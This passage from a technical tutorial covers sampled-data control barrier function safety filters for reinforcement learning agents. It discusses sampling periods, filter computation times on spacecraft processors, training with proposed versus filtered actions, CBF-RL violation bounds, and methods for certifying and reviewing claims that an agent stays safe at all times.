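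The comparison is unfair to fixed periods because the one it tests, 0.75 s, is too long. The gains in the barrier condition correspond to decay rates of 10 and 10.5 per second, so 0.75 s is more than seven times the limit of 1/a, which is about 0.1 s. A fixed period of 0.09 s would have made the comparison more useful. The printed formulas for the safe period also appear to swap the two gains, so anyone who implements the method should derive them again.

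### Keeping the clock and relaxing the condition

The sampling-aware barrier functions of Liu and colleagues (November 2025) leave the decision times alone. Instead, the quadratic program adjusts the weight ω at each sample. For a decay rate λ, a given ω corresponds to the fraction

γ = 1 − ω·e^(−λT)

so lowering ω from 1 to 0 raises γ to 1 for that step only.

With λ = 2 per second and T = 0.1 s, γ is 0.18 before any relaxation. By the feasibility bound, the filter for the disc then has a solution everywhere for top speeds up to 4.3 m/s. Fully relaxing the decay rate raises this limit to 10 m/s. Above 10 m/s, the margin alone is too large, so relaxing the decay rate cannot help.

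Besides the single-obstacle test, Liu and colleagues simulated a longer task with three obstacles. The robot had to reach one region within 5 seconds, stay there for 7, reach a second within another 6 and a third within another 4. With a fixed time step of 0.1 s, the program had a solution throughout the 22 seconds and all the safety functions stayed positive. This was one run with an exact model and an estimated curvature bound, but it suggests that a fixed time step can handle a fairly crowded task.

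### A policy trained at one rate

Variable timing suits a controller derived from equations, because engineers can recompute its action for any moment. A policy trained with one fixed period has learned only what its actions do over that period. If it learned to steer by holding each command for 0.1 s and a trigger causes it to issue a new command after 0.03 s, the old command has less than a third of its usual effect. If holds last longer than in training, the policy may overshoot.

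The mismatch is worse if the policy infers speed from its last two observations of position. At half the training period, the positions differ by half as much, and the policy behaves as if the agent were moving at half its real speed. Many agents also discount future rewards by a fixed factor per step, so the discount over a given length of time depends on the step size. With a factor of 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after 69 steps, which is 6.9 seconds at ten decisions per second but 0.69 seconds at a hundred. An agent that continues to learn while its time steps vary is therefore learning a different task from the one it was originally trained on.

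The simplest solution is to run the policy at its training rate and run only the filter more often. Between policy runs, the filter keeps the last proposed action and checks it against new measurements, either at a higher fixed rate or when a trigger fires. The action then changes within a policy step only when the filter intervenes.

In this arrangement, the margin depends on the filter's period. In the disc with γ = 1, a filter that runs at 10 Hz can keep the agent out of a strip 5 mm wide, and one that runs at 100 Hz can keep it out of a strip 0.05 mm wide. The sensors and actuators must also work at the higher rate. If they can't, a fixed period for both the policy and the filter is easier to verify than a variable one.

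### The time it takes to compute an action

The hardware sets a lower limit on the time step T. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance Control Policies*, measured how long a trained policy and several safety filters take to run on spacecraft processors. The policy, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each, steered a small spacecraft around another to inspect it. The filters enforced six barrier functions covering collisions, distance and speed.

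On three commercial boards, the policy usually took less than 1.5 milliseconds and never more than 5.3. On a radiation-tolerant processor, where it ran in C++ instead of Python, it took about 0.025 milliseconds. The choice of filter affected computing time much more. The table gives the times on the radiation-tolerant processor for random proposed actions. The typical time is the mean of the middle half of the measurements.

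| Filter | Typical time | Slowest run |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative condition, quadratic program | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Backup trajectory with 2 predicted states | 0.5 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Backup trajectory with 20 predicted states | 5.5 ms | 9.2 ms |
| One-step condition, nonlinear solver | 4 to 15 ms | 60 s |

The last entry is the time at which Dunlap and colleagues stopped the solver. The filter's typical time is short enough for it to run at 50 Hz, but its slowest runs take too long. Dunlap and colleagues note that a different solver could be much faster, and these figures are from 2024, but occasional slow runs are a general weakness of nonlinear solvers. Quadratic programs can also be slow. On one commercial board, the filter with the derivative condition typically took 4.4 milliseconds, but one run took 148, which is longer than the 100 milliseconds between decisions at 10 Hz.

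The filter's computation time also depends on the actions the agent proposes. With the policy that received all the sensor data, the slowest run of the nonlinear filter took 62 milliseconds. With random actions, or with a policy that received only position and velocity, some runs reached the 60-second limit. Timing a filter only with a well-trained agent can therefore miss its slowest cases, which may appear during early training or after a sensor fault.

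A longer period can also slow the computation. The nonlinear filter typically took longer when it predicted the state 10 seconds ahead instead of 1 second, because the state further ahead was less likely to be safe.

Dunlap and colleagues measured the computing time but not its effect on safety. While the computer works, the previous action stays in force, so the new one takes effect at a state the filter has not measured. At 10 m/s, a vehicle travels 20 cm in 20 milliseconds. If the computing time varies, so does the length of each hold. The designer can avoid this variation by releasing every action at the next sampling instant, even if it is ready earlier. The delay is then exactly one period, and the filter can predict the state at which the action will start, as Singletary, Chen and Ames do for known input delays.

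A Lipschitz margin can cover the delay without a prediction, because the state the filter used is never older than T plus the delay. In the disc with a = 1, a delay of 20 milliseconds raises the linear margin from 0.4 to 0.48. The second-derivative margin is harder to extend to delays, because its proof assumes that the new action starts at the measured state.

### A procedure for setting the period

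The hardware limit, the margin and the feasibility bound depend on one another, so a designer may have to repeat these steps. Suppose, for example, that the point in the disc can reach 15 m/s.

1. **Find the smallest period the hardware allows.** Measure the whole loop from sensor to actuator, with random proposals and with states near and outside the boundary. Use the slowest runs and add a reserve. Give the solver a time limit and a fallback action. Suppose the result is T = 0.1 s, and that the filter predicts the state at which its action starts.

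2. **Compute the margin for that period.** For the second-derivative margin, this means finding M over all the actions that the filter may return. Here M = 2v² = 450, so ν = ½TM = 22.5. With a local margin, the time to compute it counts towards T.

3. **Test whether a solution always exists.** If the bound min(γ/Γ, 2m/M) is at least T, it does. If the bound is smaller, check the tightened condition directly on a fine grid of states, since the bound may be too strict. In the disc, the exact limit for γ = 1 is 1/v = 0.067 s, so the filter has no solution at the centre.

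4. **Change whatever causes the failure.** If γ/Γ is the smaller limit, raise γ towards 1 first, which costs nothing in hardware. If 2m/M is the smaller one, shorten the period or narrow the range of actions. If m cannot be positive, neither will help, and the designer needs a different h, for example one that includes the velocity. In the disc, γ is already 1, so the choice is between a faster computer and a lower speed limit. A limit of 8 m/s raises the longest period to 0.125 s.

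5. **Check how much of the safe set remains.** At 8 m/s and T = 0.1 s, the filter always has a solution, but the physical margin is v²T² = 0.64, and a slow agent may be unable to use the outer 40 cm of a disc with a radius of 1 m. Halving the period reduces this strip to about 8 cm. Keeping the period and lowering the speed limit to 3 m/s reduces it to about 5 cm.

6. **Repeat the measurements after every change.** A new h or a more elaborate margin changes the computing time, and narrower limits on the actions change both m and M.

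## Training and deploying an agent with a sampled safety filter

A safety filter can run during training, after training, or both. An agent that trains with a filter learns from the actions the filter lets through, which are not always the ones the agent proposed. The filter makes training safer, but the resulting policy may be unsafe without it.

### Proposed and executed actions

Suppose an agent is 5 cm from a wall and proposes to drive towards it at 0.8 m/s. With a = 1 per second, the filter reduces this to 0.05 m/s, and the agent moves 0.5 cm during a 0.1 s hold. The learning algorithm needs an action to go with the starting state, reward and next state from this step.

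If the agent records the proposal, it learns that proposing 0.8 m/s moves it 0.5 cm. This holds while the filter is running, so the filter is in effect part of the environment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* formalises this as a filtered decision process, in which each proposal leads to the next state and the reward of the filtered action. The agent then faces an ordinary learning problem, but it has no reason to propose 0.05 m/s instead of 0.8 m/s, because both have the same result. If someone later switches the filter off, proposing 0.8 m/s takes the agent 3 cm into the wall in a single hold.

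If the algorithm records the executed action, it learns that driving at 0.05 m/s moves the agent 0.5 cm, which is true with or without the filter. An agent that learns a model of its own dynamics needs this record, because a model trained on the actions the policy chose before filtering would predict that high speeds hardly move the agent near walls. However, the executed actions include none that the filter would reject, so the agent can only extrapolate to those.

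Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of the actions the policy drew, so substituting the executed action for the drawn one is a mistake. The update no longer estimates the gradient of the expected reward. Suppose the policy draws its speed from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. The executed speed of 0.05 m/s is 3.75 standard deviations below the mean, so the policy would almost never have drawn it. With the same reward, this speed would shift the mean 3.75 times as far as a draw one standard deviation away.

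The safest practice is to log both the proposed and the filtered action and use each for its proper purpose. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) train on the proposed action even when the filter has changed it. In CBF-RL, Yang and colleagues store three next positions for every step: the one the proposed action would have produced, the one the filtered action should produce, and the one the simulator returned. Both groups use proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method.

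### Whether a filter limits what the agent can learn

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* shows that a filter need not reduce performance, although engineers often assume that it does because it restricts exploration. The paper's main theorem, like the result by Zhang and colleagues, assumes a perfect filter, which changes only the actions that would take the agent out of the largest set in which it can stay safe. It also assumes that training starts inside this set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time.

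Any policy run through the filter behaves safely, so it cannot earn more than the best safe policy. The filter leaves the best safe policy unchanged, so the agent can still find it. The highest achievable reward with the filter therefore equals the reward of the best safe policy. A policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered process is also within ε of the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays on during deployment.

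A filter built on a barrier condition usually rejects some safe actions, because it uses a margin or a γ below 1. The agent can still do as well as the best policy that the filter leaves unchanged, but that policy may earn less than the best safe one. For example, in the disc with the linear Lipschitz margin and a = 1, a slow agent may be unable to use the outer 23 cm, and more training will not recover any reward that lies there.

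The experiments test two filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. In one task the car drives to a goal between pillars, and in the other it circles as fast as possible inside a square wall. The more reliable filter simulates the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy. It accepts the action only if the simulated car reaches a known safe state, such as a standstill, within a fixed time. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs per task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of agents trained without a filter. The other filter, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods.

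In the circling task, the agent with the simulation-based filter also learned faster. This task rewards high speed near a wall, so an unfiltered agent loses much of its training time to crashes. The filter made less difference to learning speed in the other task, where the direct route to the goal is often free of obstacles.

In both the theorem and the experiments, a failure is an unsafe state at some time step, so they support a claim of safety only at the time steps. A designer who wants to cover the time between steps has to include it in the filter's definition of a safe action.

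The same goes for the predictive filter in *Safety Filtering While Training*, by Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig. This kind of filter checks the states that a discrete-time model predicts, so with an exact model and no extra margin it supports safety at the sampling instants. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* cites this work as evidence that filtering speeds up learning. The theorem describes the best policy that training with the filter can reach, so it is consistent with the chattering that can occur when a filter keeps overriding the agent. A policy trained without the filter could not adapt to it during training.

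### The physics step and the policy step

A simulator advances the state in physics steps, often only a few milliseconds long because contacts and stiff joints need fine time resolution. The policy usually chooses actions less often, and the simulator holds each one for several physics steps. The filter can run at either rate.

A filter that runs once per policy step has the same sampling period as the policy, no matter how short the physics steps are. Shorter physics steps make the simulation more accurate, but they do not let the filter react sooner.

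In the spacecraft study, a small spacecraft has to inspect another one, and its policy chooses thrusts and torques only every 10 seconds. This long step helps training by reducing the number of decisions per episode. But Dunlap and colleagues use the derivative condition, which assumes continuous control, and they warn that a filter running at such a low rate can fail. They therefore update both the simulated state and the filter every second.

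The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kg and can produce 1 N of thrust along each axis. Full thrust along one axis for 10 seconds changes its speed by 0.83 m/s and moves it about 4.2 m further than it would have gone without thrust. One second of full thrust changes its speed by 0.083 m/s and moves it about 4 cm further. Running the filter every second instead of every 10 seconds therefore reduces the distance that thrust can add between checks by a factor of a hundred.

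Between policy decisions, the filter uses its own previous output as the new proposal, so a correction persists. If the filter has to reduce the thrust for only one second, the spacecraft keeps the reduced thrust until the policy acts again, up to nine seconds later. Reusing the policy's original proposal instead would restore full thrust sooner, but the action could then change more often within a policy step.

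Dunlap and colleagues compared agents trained and deployed with the filter to agents trained and deployed without it. They trained each version ten times and tested the trained agents on the same 100 cases.

| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps that violated any constraint | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Time steps that violated the minimum separation | 0.14% | 0% |
| Typical duration of the inspection | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |
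| Typical total change in velocity, a measure of fuel use | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |

Both kinds of agent completed the inspection, but the filtered ones used almost 50% more fuel. The minimum separation from the other spacecraft was the only constraint without a slack variable, and the filtered agents never violated it at a recorded step. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to conflicts between constraints, which the slack variables resolve by allowing some constraints to be violated. The filter has no margin for its one-second hold, so sampling could also have caused some of these small violations. The percentages do not separate the two causes.

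These results are experimental evidence for safety at the sampling instants. Without a margin, the derivative condition does not guarantee safety even at those instants. The agents trained with the filter also used it during the tests, so the results do not show how they would behave without it.

van Wijk, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Spacecraft Inspection via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Discrete Control Barrier Functions*, address the same kind of mission with a discrete-time condition. With an accurate model and an available action at every step, such a condition supports a claim of safety at the sampling instants, even for a long period.

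### The filter and the reward in CBF-RL

CBF-RL aims to train an agent with a safety filter and then remove the filter, so the agent has to learn to propose safe actions itself. Yang and colleagues want to do this on a humanoid robot because its onboard computer has little time to spare and because a filter needs a more accurate estimate of the robot's state than noisy sensors provide.

The method applies the filter to a reduced model, such as the position of the robot's body in the plane, and treats its velocity u as the action. The filter is the closed-form one described earlier, with L_f h = 0. It needs no solver, which matters when a graphics card simulates 4,096 robots at once. A proposal u_p clears the derivative condition by

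s = ∇h(q)·u_p + a·h(q)

and if s is negative, the filter replaces the proposal with the nearest velocity u that meets the condition.

The reward gains a term that depends on the proposal:

r_cbf = w·[min(s, 0) + exp(−|u_p − u|²/σ²) − 1]

Both parts are zero if the filter accepts the proposal. Otherwise, the first part falls in proportion to the shortfall, and the second falls with the size of the correction but never below −1. The correction has length |s|/|∇h|, so if h measures distance, both parts depend only on the shortfall. The agent can now distinguish a proposal of 0.05 m/s at the wall from one of 0.8 m/s, although both lead to the same position.

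In the navigation experiment, w is 100 and σ is 0.5. A shortfall of 0.1 lowers the agent's reward by about 14 points in that step. A collision lowers it by 1 point, and a step at full speed straight towards the goal adds 20. The barrier term is therefore a much stronger signal than the collision penalty, and the agent receives it before hitting anything.

### A bound on the violation

The filter in CBF-RL uses the continuous-time condition in a simulation that moves in discrete steps. Yang and colleagues bound the resulting error. With T for the step and a for the decay rate, which they write as Δt and α, their theorem states that

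h(q_k) ≥ (1 − aT)^k·h(q_0) − μ/(aT)

for every k. The number μ is the largest error of the linear approximation of h over one step. The theorem requires 0 < aT ≤ 1, a continuously differentiable h, and a closed and bounded set K that contains the starting state and that the filtered system never leaves at the sampling times.

The proof compares one step with its linear approximation and then adds up the errors:

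1. The position after a step is q_k + T·u_k. Let R be the difference between h there and its linear approximation, so that h(q_(k+1)) = h(q_k) + T·∇h(q_k)·u_k + R.
2. The filter ensures ∇h(q_k)·u_k ≥ −a·h(q_k), which gives h(q_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − aT)·h(q_k) − |R|.
3. All samples lie in K, and the controller is continuous, so |R| has a finite maximum μ over the steps that start there.
4. Write ρ = 1 − aT. Applying the inequality k times gives h(q_k) ≥ ρ^k·h(q_0) − μ·(1 + ρ + … + ρ^(k−1)).
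5. The sum in brackets is at most 1/(1 − ρ) = 1/(aT), which completes the proof.

The violation bound μ/(aT) goes to zero as the step size T does. R measures how much the gradient of h changes along the step, multiplied by the length of the step. As T shrinks, the length shrinks in proportion and the gradient can change less along the step, so μ shrinks faster than T. This argument needs a single set K that works for all short steps.

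### The disc reaches the bound

In the disc, the linear approximation misses exactly −T²|u|². At a top speed of v, this gives μ = T²v², and the bound on the violation becomes

μ/(aT) = Tv²/a

which is the floor found earlier for an agent that rides the constraint. If the agent starts on the edge and moves at full speed,

h_k = −(Tv²/a)·(1 − (1 − aT)^k)

This approaches the floor as k grows and reaches it in one step if aT = 1, so no general bound in terms of a, T and μ can be tighter.

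A suitable set K exists here too. If h is at least −Tv²/a, its next value is at least (1 − aT)·(−Tv²/a) − T²v², which equals −Tv²/a. The slightly enlarged disc where h ≥ −Tv²/a can therefore serve as K. The enlarged disc for the longest period under consideration also works for all shorter ones.

### What the bound covers

The theorem bounds the safety violation only at the sampling instants. Yang and colleagues state this restriction and refer to other work for the time between samples. Their filter has no margin, but adding a margin of ν = μ/T to the right-hand side of the derivative condition would cancel the error in step 2 and remove the floor. In the disc, this margin is Tv² = 0.1, the same as the second-derivative margin.

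For a point whose velocity is the action, the Euler step is exact, so the theorem need not account for model error. A real robot does not follow the filtered velocity exactly, and this error has the same effect as a fixed error in a learned model. If h is a distance and a = 1 per second, an error of 0.1 m/s can lower the floor by 10 cm, however short the time step is.

The theorem also assumes a fixed controller that depends continuously on the state, whereas a training agent adds random noise to its actions and keeps changing its policy. The proof still works if μ is the maximum over all actions the filter may return, but this requires a limit on the actions, which a normal distribution without a cut-off does not provide.

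The navigation experiment has a more serious gap. The agent has to avoid several round obstacles and four walls, and h is the smallest of the distances to them. This function has corners where two distances are equal, so it is not continuously differentiable. The closed-form filter uses only the gradient for the nearest obstacle or wall.

Suppose the agent is 5 cm from each of two walls that meet in a corner, and is heading diagonally into the corner at 1 m/s. With a = 1 per second, the filter nearly stops its motion towards one wall but lets it approach the other at 0.71 m/s. At the next sample the other wall is nearer, so the filter restricts motion towards that wall instead. On average, the agent approaches both walls at about 0.4 m/s, and with a very short period it passes through the corner after about 0.14 s. A shorter period only makes the filter switch faster. As before, the remedy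 is a separate condition for each function, which requires a quadratic program with more than one constraint. An agent heading for a goal seldom drives into a corner, so a filter with this weakness can still have a high success rate.

### Success rates with and without the filter

Yang and colleagues trained agents with the filter, the reward term, both, or neither, then tested the agents in 1,000 random environments. A run succeeded if the agent reached its goal.

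| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

The agent trained with only the filter performs worst when it runs without the filter, even worse than the agent trained without any protection. Without the reward term, it had no incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions, and the filter kept it from experiencing their consequences.

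The reward term accounts for most of the safety that remains without the filter. The difference between 92.7 and 91.9 percent could easily be due to chance with 1,000 environments, so this test does not show that adding the filter to the reward term produces a better final policy. The filter did make training faster and prevented violations during it, which is reason enough to use it when training on a real machine.

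The combination has a clearer advantage under disturbances. In a further test, random noise with a standard deviation of 20 percent of the agent's top speed changed its velocity in both training and testing. Without the filter, the agent with both components succeeded in 91.7 percent of runs, compared with 87.6 percent for the agent with only the reward term. This difference is about three times its standard error, which reflects the random choice of test environments but not the variation between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning.

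Removing the filter still raises the number of failures from 10 to 73 per 1,000 runs for the agent trained with both components. These results support an empirical claim about how often the agent succeeds, but the theorem does not apply to the unfiltered agent, because nothing forces its actions to satisfy the barrier condition. Keeping the filter is safer if the robot can run it.

### A humanoid robot at 50 decisions per second

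Yang and colleagues also trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and transferred them from simulation to the real robot without further training. The policy chooses an action every 0.02 s (50 Hz), which sets target positions for the 12 joints of the lower body. The training simulation uses a step of 0.005 s, so the robot holds each action for four simulation steps.

They justify using the continuous-time condition on the grounds that simulators for reinforcement learning normally take small steps. But the relevant period is the filter's, which they do not state for the humanoid. Their algorithm filters each proposed action once, which would mean every 0.02 s. If the filter instead rechecks the same proposal in every simulation step, the period is 0.005 s. In the disc with a = 1 and a speed of 1 m/s, the violation at the samples would be up to 1 cm with a period of 0.02 s and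 up to 2.5 mm with 0.005 s.

Curvature probably matters less for the robot's two tasks than this comparison suggests. One safety function is the distance to a cylindrical obstacle, and curvature helps around a round obstacle. The other is the distance from the swinging foot to the front of the next stair, which is linear in the foot's position. The larger uncertainty is how closely the whole robot follows the reduced model. The barrier condition restricts the velocity of the body or foot, but the policy outputs joint positions. The description of the tests specifies the reward for both tasks, but not how a filtered velocity is converted into joint targets during training.

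On the real robot, the policies ran without a filter. The robot located obstacles with a depth camera and changed its speed to avoid them, even when the operator's command would have led to a collision. It then climbed wooden stairs with 14 cm steps, using only measurements of its own joints and motion. Indoors it also climbed 30 cm steps, where it caught its feet and stumbled when running a policy trained without the barrier components. Outdoors it climbed two kinds of concrete stairs.

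These tests show that the learned behaviour can transfer to hardware, which is an achievement for a machine this complex. They are demonstrations and do not include failure rates, so they do not establish any of the three kinds of claim as a guarantee.

### Keeping a filter for the edge of the safe set

A designer can train a policy with a barrier penalty and still run a safety filter once the policy is deployed. Shaw Cortez, Drgona and colleagues (2022) do both in *Differentiable Predictive Control with Safety Guarantees*, though their policy does not learn by trial and error. They simulate the system over several steps with a known model, differentiate the total cost with respect to the parameters of a neural network, and adjust those parameters to reduce the cost.

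During training, the cost includes a penalty whenever the policy violates

h(x_(k+1)) − h(x_k) + α(h(x_k)) ≥ d

where d is a small positive number. This is the one-step condition with a margin. As in CBF-RL, the penalty encourages the policy to stay safe by itself, but the guarantee comes from the filter that runs afterwards.

That filter acts only when the measured state lies in a band along the edge of the safe set. Elsewhere, the policy's action goes straight to the actuators. The band must be wide enough that the system can't cross it between two samples, so every path to the edge includes at least one sample in the band. If h changes by at most l_h per unit of distance and the state's speed is at most Δ, even with disturbances, a band that extends beyond h = l_h·TΔ is wide enough.

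Inside the band, the filter enforces the derivative condition with a linear Lipschitz margin and an allowance for the largest permitted disturbance. Shaw Cortez and colleagues prove that the system then stays in the safe set at all times, including between samples. This is the only work compared here that supports that claim. The proof requires exact bounds on the dynamics and the disturbance and, at every point in the band, an available action that meets the tightened condition.

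The restriction to a band makes such an action easier to find. In the researchers' example, a variable x has to follow a moving reference x_r inside a corridor, with h = 0.2 − (x − x_r)² and a period of 0.01 s. In the middle of the corridor, the gradient of h is zero, so the action has no influence on dh/dt, and a filter that enforces the tightened condition there needs a high decay rate. The researchers calculate that a standard way of verifying the condition would require a rate of at least 41 per second and actions of up to 4.97, while the actuator limit is 2. With a band that covers values of h up to 0.03, a decay rate of 0.5 per second and actions within the limit are enough.

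The simulations compared a policy trained on the correct reference with one trained on the wrong reference. The first stayed clear of the band, so the filter never solved its quadratic program. The second left the corridor when it ran without the filter, but stayed inside with it. These results confirm that the method works as designed on a system with one variable and an exact model, but they provide little evidence about how it would scale.

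Switching the filter on at the edge of the band can produce abrupt actions. In the example, the allowance for disturbances is about 0.27, but at h = 0.03 the decay term permits a loss of only 0.015 per second. So as soon as the state enters the band, the filter forces h to rise by at least 0.25 per second if there is no disturbance. If the policy steers the state outwards, the filter turns it back until it leaves the band, and the policy soon steers it in again. To reduce this switching, Shaw Cortez and colleagues suggest widening the band or penalising large changes between successive actions. Their method also requires a relative degree of 1.

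## Checking a claim that the agent is safe at all times

A reviewer can settle much of a safety claim by reading, before running any tests. The reviewer should check the time model first, because a proof about sampling instants can't support a claim about all times, even if the tests are good. The next checks are the time steps in the experiments, whether a safe action exists at every state, the constants that determine the margin, and finally the tests.

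Readers can practice on a claim in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), which reports 100 percent safety for a simulated vehicle that has to stay in its lane and a simulated quadrotor that has to fly a vertical loop below a ceiling. The paper's filter lets an action pass only if a learned backup policy can still bring the system safely to a small, certified set of states.

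### The time model of the proof

To show that an agent is safe at all times when it holds each action between samples, a proof must explicitly cover every t between t_k and t_(k+1). A proof for a controller u(x) that acts at every instant does not cover held actions, and a proof for the model x_(k+1) = F(x_k, u_k) covers only the sampling instants. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) gives a condition that covers the whole interval. The condition is checked at t_k, includes a Lipschitz-type constant, and implies that the derivative condition holds until t_(k+1).

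Phrases such as "negligible sampling time" or "sufficiently fast" often appear where a proof switches between continuous and discrete time, and a reviewer should look there for a numerical bound on the time step. The first design rule in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes a negligible sampling time, which no discrete-time system has. A second rule replaces this assumption with an inequality for the time step. For a robot with speeds up to 1 m/s, accelerations within ±1 m/s² and turning rates within ±1 radian per second, the inequality holds for time steps up to about 0.19 s. The second rule also assumes that at most one obstacle is critical at a time, so it does not cover a narrow gap between two obstacles.

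Yun and colleagues state a theorem that the sampled states stay safe, and that the states in between do too if the control rate is sufficiently fast. But their constraint, as stated, is the derivative condition applied along the backup trajectory, with no margin. In the disc, with a backup policy that drives the point to the centre, this constraint would allow the tangential step out of the disc at any control rate. A reviewer should therefore ask what margin the software adds and for which T.

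The filter also checks the backup trajectory at only a finite number of points. For the quadrotor, the reported number of constraints implies 101 points. This second time grid needs its own allowance for what happens between the points.

### What a log can hide

The next things to find are the sampling period T, the interval τ between recorded states, and the integrator, which is the numerical method that advances the simulated state.

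Suppose h changes by at most L per second. Every moment of a run is within τ/2 of a recorded one, so

true minimum of h ≥ recorded minimum − Lτ/2

The humanoid in CBF-RL has a policy step of 0.02 s and a simulation step of 0.005 s. With L = 1 m/s, a dip of 10 mm can go unrecorded if the state is logged once per policy step, or 2.5 mm if it is logged once per simulation step.

Two neighbouring records h₁ and h₂ give a sharper bound. Starting from the first record, h can fall at rate L, and it has to be back at h₂ when the interval ends. The two limiting lines cross at

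(h₁ + h₂ − Lτ)/2

If this value is non-negative for every pair of neighbours, the recorded run was safe at all times. A logged minimum of 4 mm may not be enough to show this when τ = 0.02 s, but it is enough when τ = 0.005 s.

L equals the top speed only if h is a distance. In the disc, L is 2 per second at a speed of 1 m/s.

The logging interval can affect a comparison between methods. In the quadrotor task of Yun and colleagues, an agent trained with a heavy penalty for violations was safe in 99.9 percent of episodes, and its worst recorded violation was 4 mm. If the log has a record every 0.01 s, a quadrotor moving vertically at 0.8 m/s can commit a violation of that size between records. The difference between 99.9 and 100 percent therefore means little unless the records are frequent enough to catch such violations.

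Logging at short intervals doesn't help if the simulated path is wrong. A body that accelerates from rest at 10 m/s² covers 5 m in one second. The Euler method with a step of 5 milliseconds gives a distance 2.5 cm too short, so a body accelerating towards a wall would hit it earlier than the simulation shows. To find such errors, the reviewer can replay the recorded actions with a step ten times smaller and compare the lowest values of h from the two runs.

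### A safe action at every state

A proof that the agent is safe at all times requires a safe action at every state in the safe set. Logs can't establish this, because the set has infinitely many states and logs cover only the ones the agent visited. A well-trained agent also seldom visits the edge of the set, where the filter is most likely to find no safe action.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, show how a finite number of checks can cover them all. They count a state as safe when h ≤ 0. With the sign reversed, the property they check is

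h(f(x)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x) for every x with h(x) ≥ 0

where f(x) is the state one period later under a fixed controller that respects the action limits. This is the one-step condition. If the controller meets it everywhere in the safe set, a suitable action exists everywhere.

At each sample x̄, they test a stricter condition:

h(f(x̄)) ≥ (1 − γ_s)·h(x̄) + δ

with γ_s ≤ γ and δ ≥ 0. The surplus covers the states around the sample. Let L_h and L_f be Lipschitz constants of h and f, and let x be a state at most ε away from x̄:

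1. The next value h(f(x)) is at most L_h·L_f·ε lower than h(f(x̄)).
2. The current value h(x) is at most L_h·ε higher than h(x̄).
3. The amount by which x meets the one-step condition is therefore at least δ + (γ − γ_s)·h(x̄) − L_h(L_f + 1 − γ)·ε.

This amount is non-negative if

ε ≤ (δ + (γ − γ_s)·h_low) / (L_h·(L_f + 1 − γ))

where h_low is the lowest value of h in the part of the set under test. Deep inside the safe set h_low is large, so the samples can be further apart. The algorithm uses this in four steps:

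1. Estimate L_h and L_f.
2. Divide the safe set into layers according to the value of h.
3. Calculate the permitted spacing for each layer.
4. Fill each layer with samples at that spacing and test them all. If one fails, there is no certificate.

A valid h can fail the test at the samples, because the test is stricter than the property it checks. If a sample fails, the designer can add it to the training data and learn a new h.

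The paper's example has two state variables and an action between −2 and 2. The state must stay in a ring around the origin with inner radius 0.4 and outer radius 2.8, and h is a small neural network. For γ = 0.4, the paper's constants give a spacing of about 0.003 at the edge and 0.04 in the innermost layer.

| γ | Samples with one spacing for the whole set | Samples with layers | Number of layers | Time with layers |
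|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,788,210 | 273,676 | 32 | 15.1 s |
| 0.6 | 2,294,426 | 139,697 | 20 | 9.7 s |
| 0.8 | 2,064,837 | 111,581 | 11 | 5.7 s |

The layers reduce the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 19. Increasing γ also reduces the number of samples, but the certified property is weaker because it allows the system to approach the edge faster. In each case the certified set leaves out a very thin strip at the edge, where h is below 0.009.

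The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with only 100 points in each dimension would have 10²⁰ points for the ten-dimensional quadrotor of Yun and colleagues. Mulagaleti and Del Prete also derive a version with random samples, but the number of samples still grows exponentially, and the certificate holds only with a certain confidence. The confidence levels of the layers multiply, so 99 percent for each of 32 layers gives about 72 percent for the whole set.

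*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels, 2025) checks whole boxes of states instead of single samples. For each box, the algorithm finds the best action at the centre and uses a conservative bound to test whether that action works throughout the box. If it doesn't, the algorithm splits the box and tries again. It needs no fixed controller, and it can return a counterexample, which is a state where no available action meets the condition. Learning and verifying a barrier function took about 8 minutes for a system with two state variables and 12 minutes for a cart-pole system with four. The computing time again grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

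Their algorithm stops splitting at a minimum box size, so it may reject a valid function, but it never accepts an invalid one. The verifier in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) also errs only by rejecting valid functions.

### Why the certificate covers only the samples

In Mulagaleti and Del Prete's example, f is a fourth-order Runge-Kutta step of 0.1 s. The inequality compares h only at the start and end of the step, so it doesn't check the states in between. Adding more samples of the state space still leaves those states unchecked.

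Near the inner edge of the ring, the state can move at up to about 2.8 units per second, or 0.28 per step. A straight move of that length between two points on the inner edge would cut about 0.025 units into the forbidden hole. The certificate rules this out only if the certified set stays far enough from the hole.

Adding the zero-order margin β of Tan and colleagues to the test at every sample would extend the certificate to all times, but in this example the margin would be very large. At the state (0, 2), which the designer wants to keep safe, the top speed is 5 units per second. With L_h = 1.69 and T = 0.1 s, β therefore has to be at least 0.84. Since h never exceeds about 1.0, every hold would have to end in the innermost part of the set. At T = 0.01 s the margin would be about 0.08, but the designer would have to certify h again for the new period.

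### The constants behind the margin

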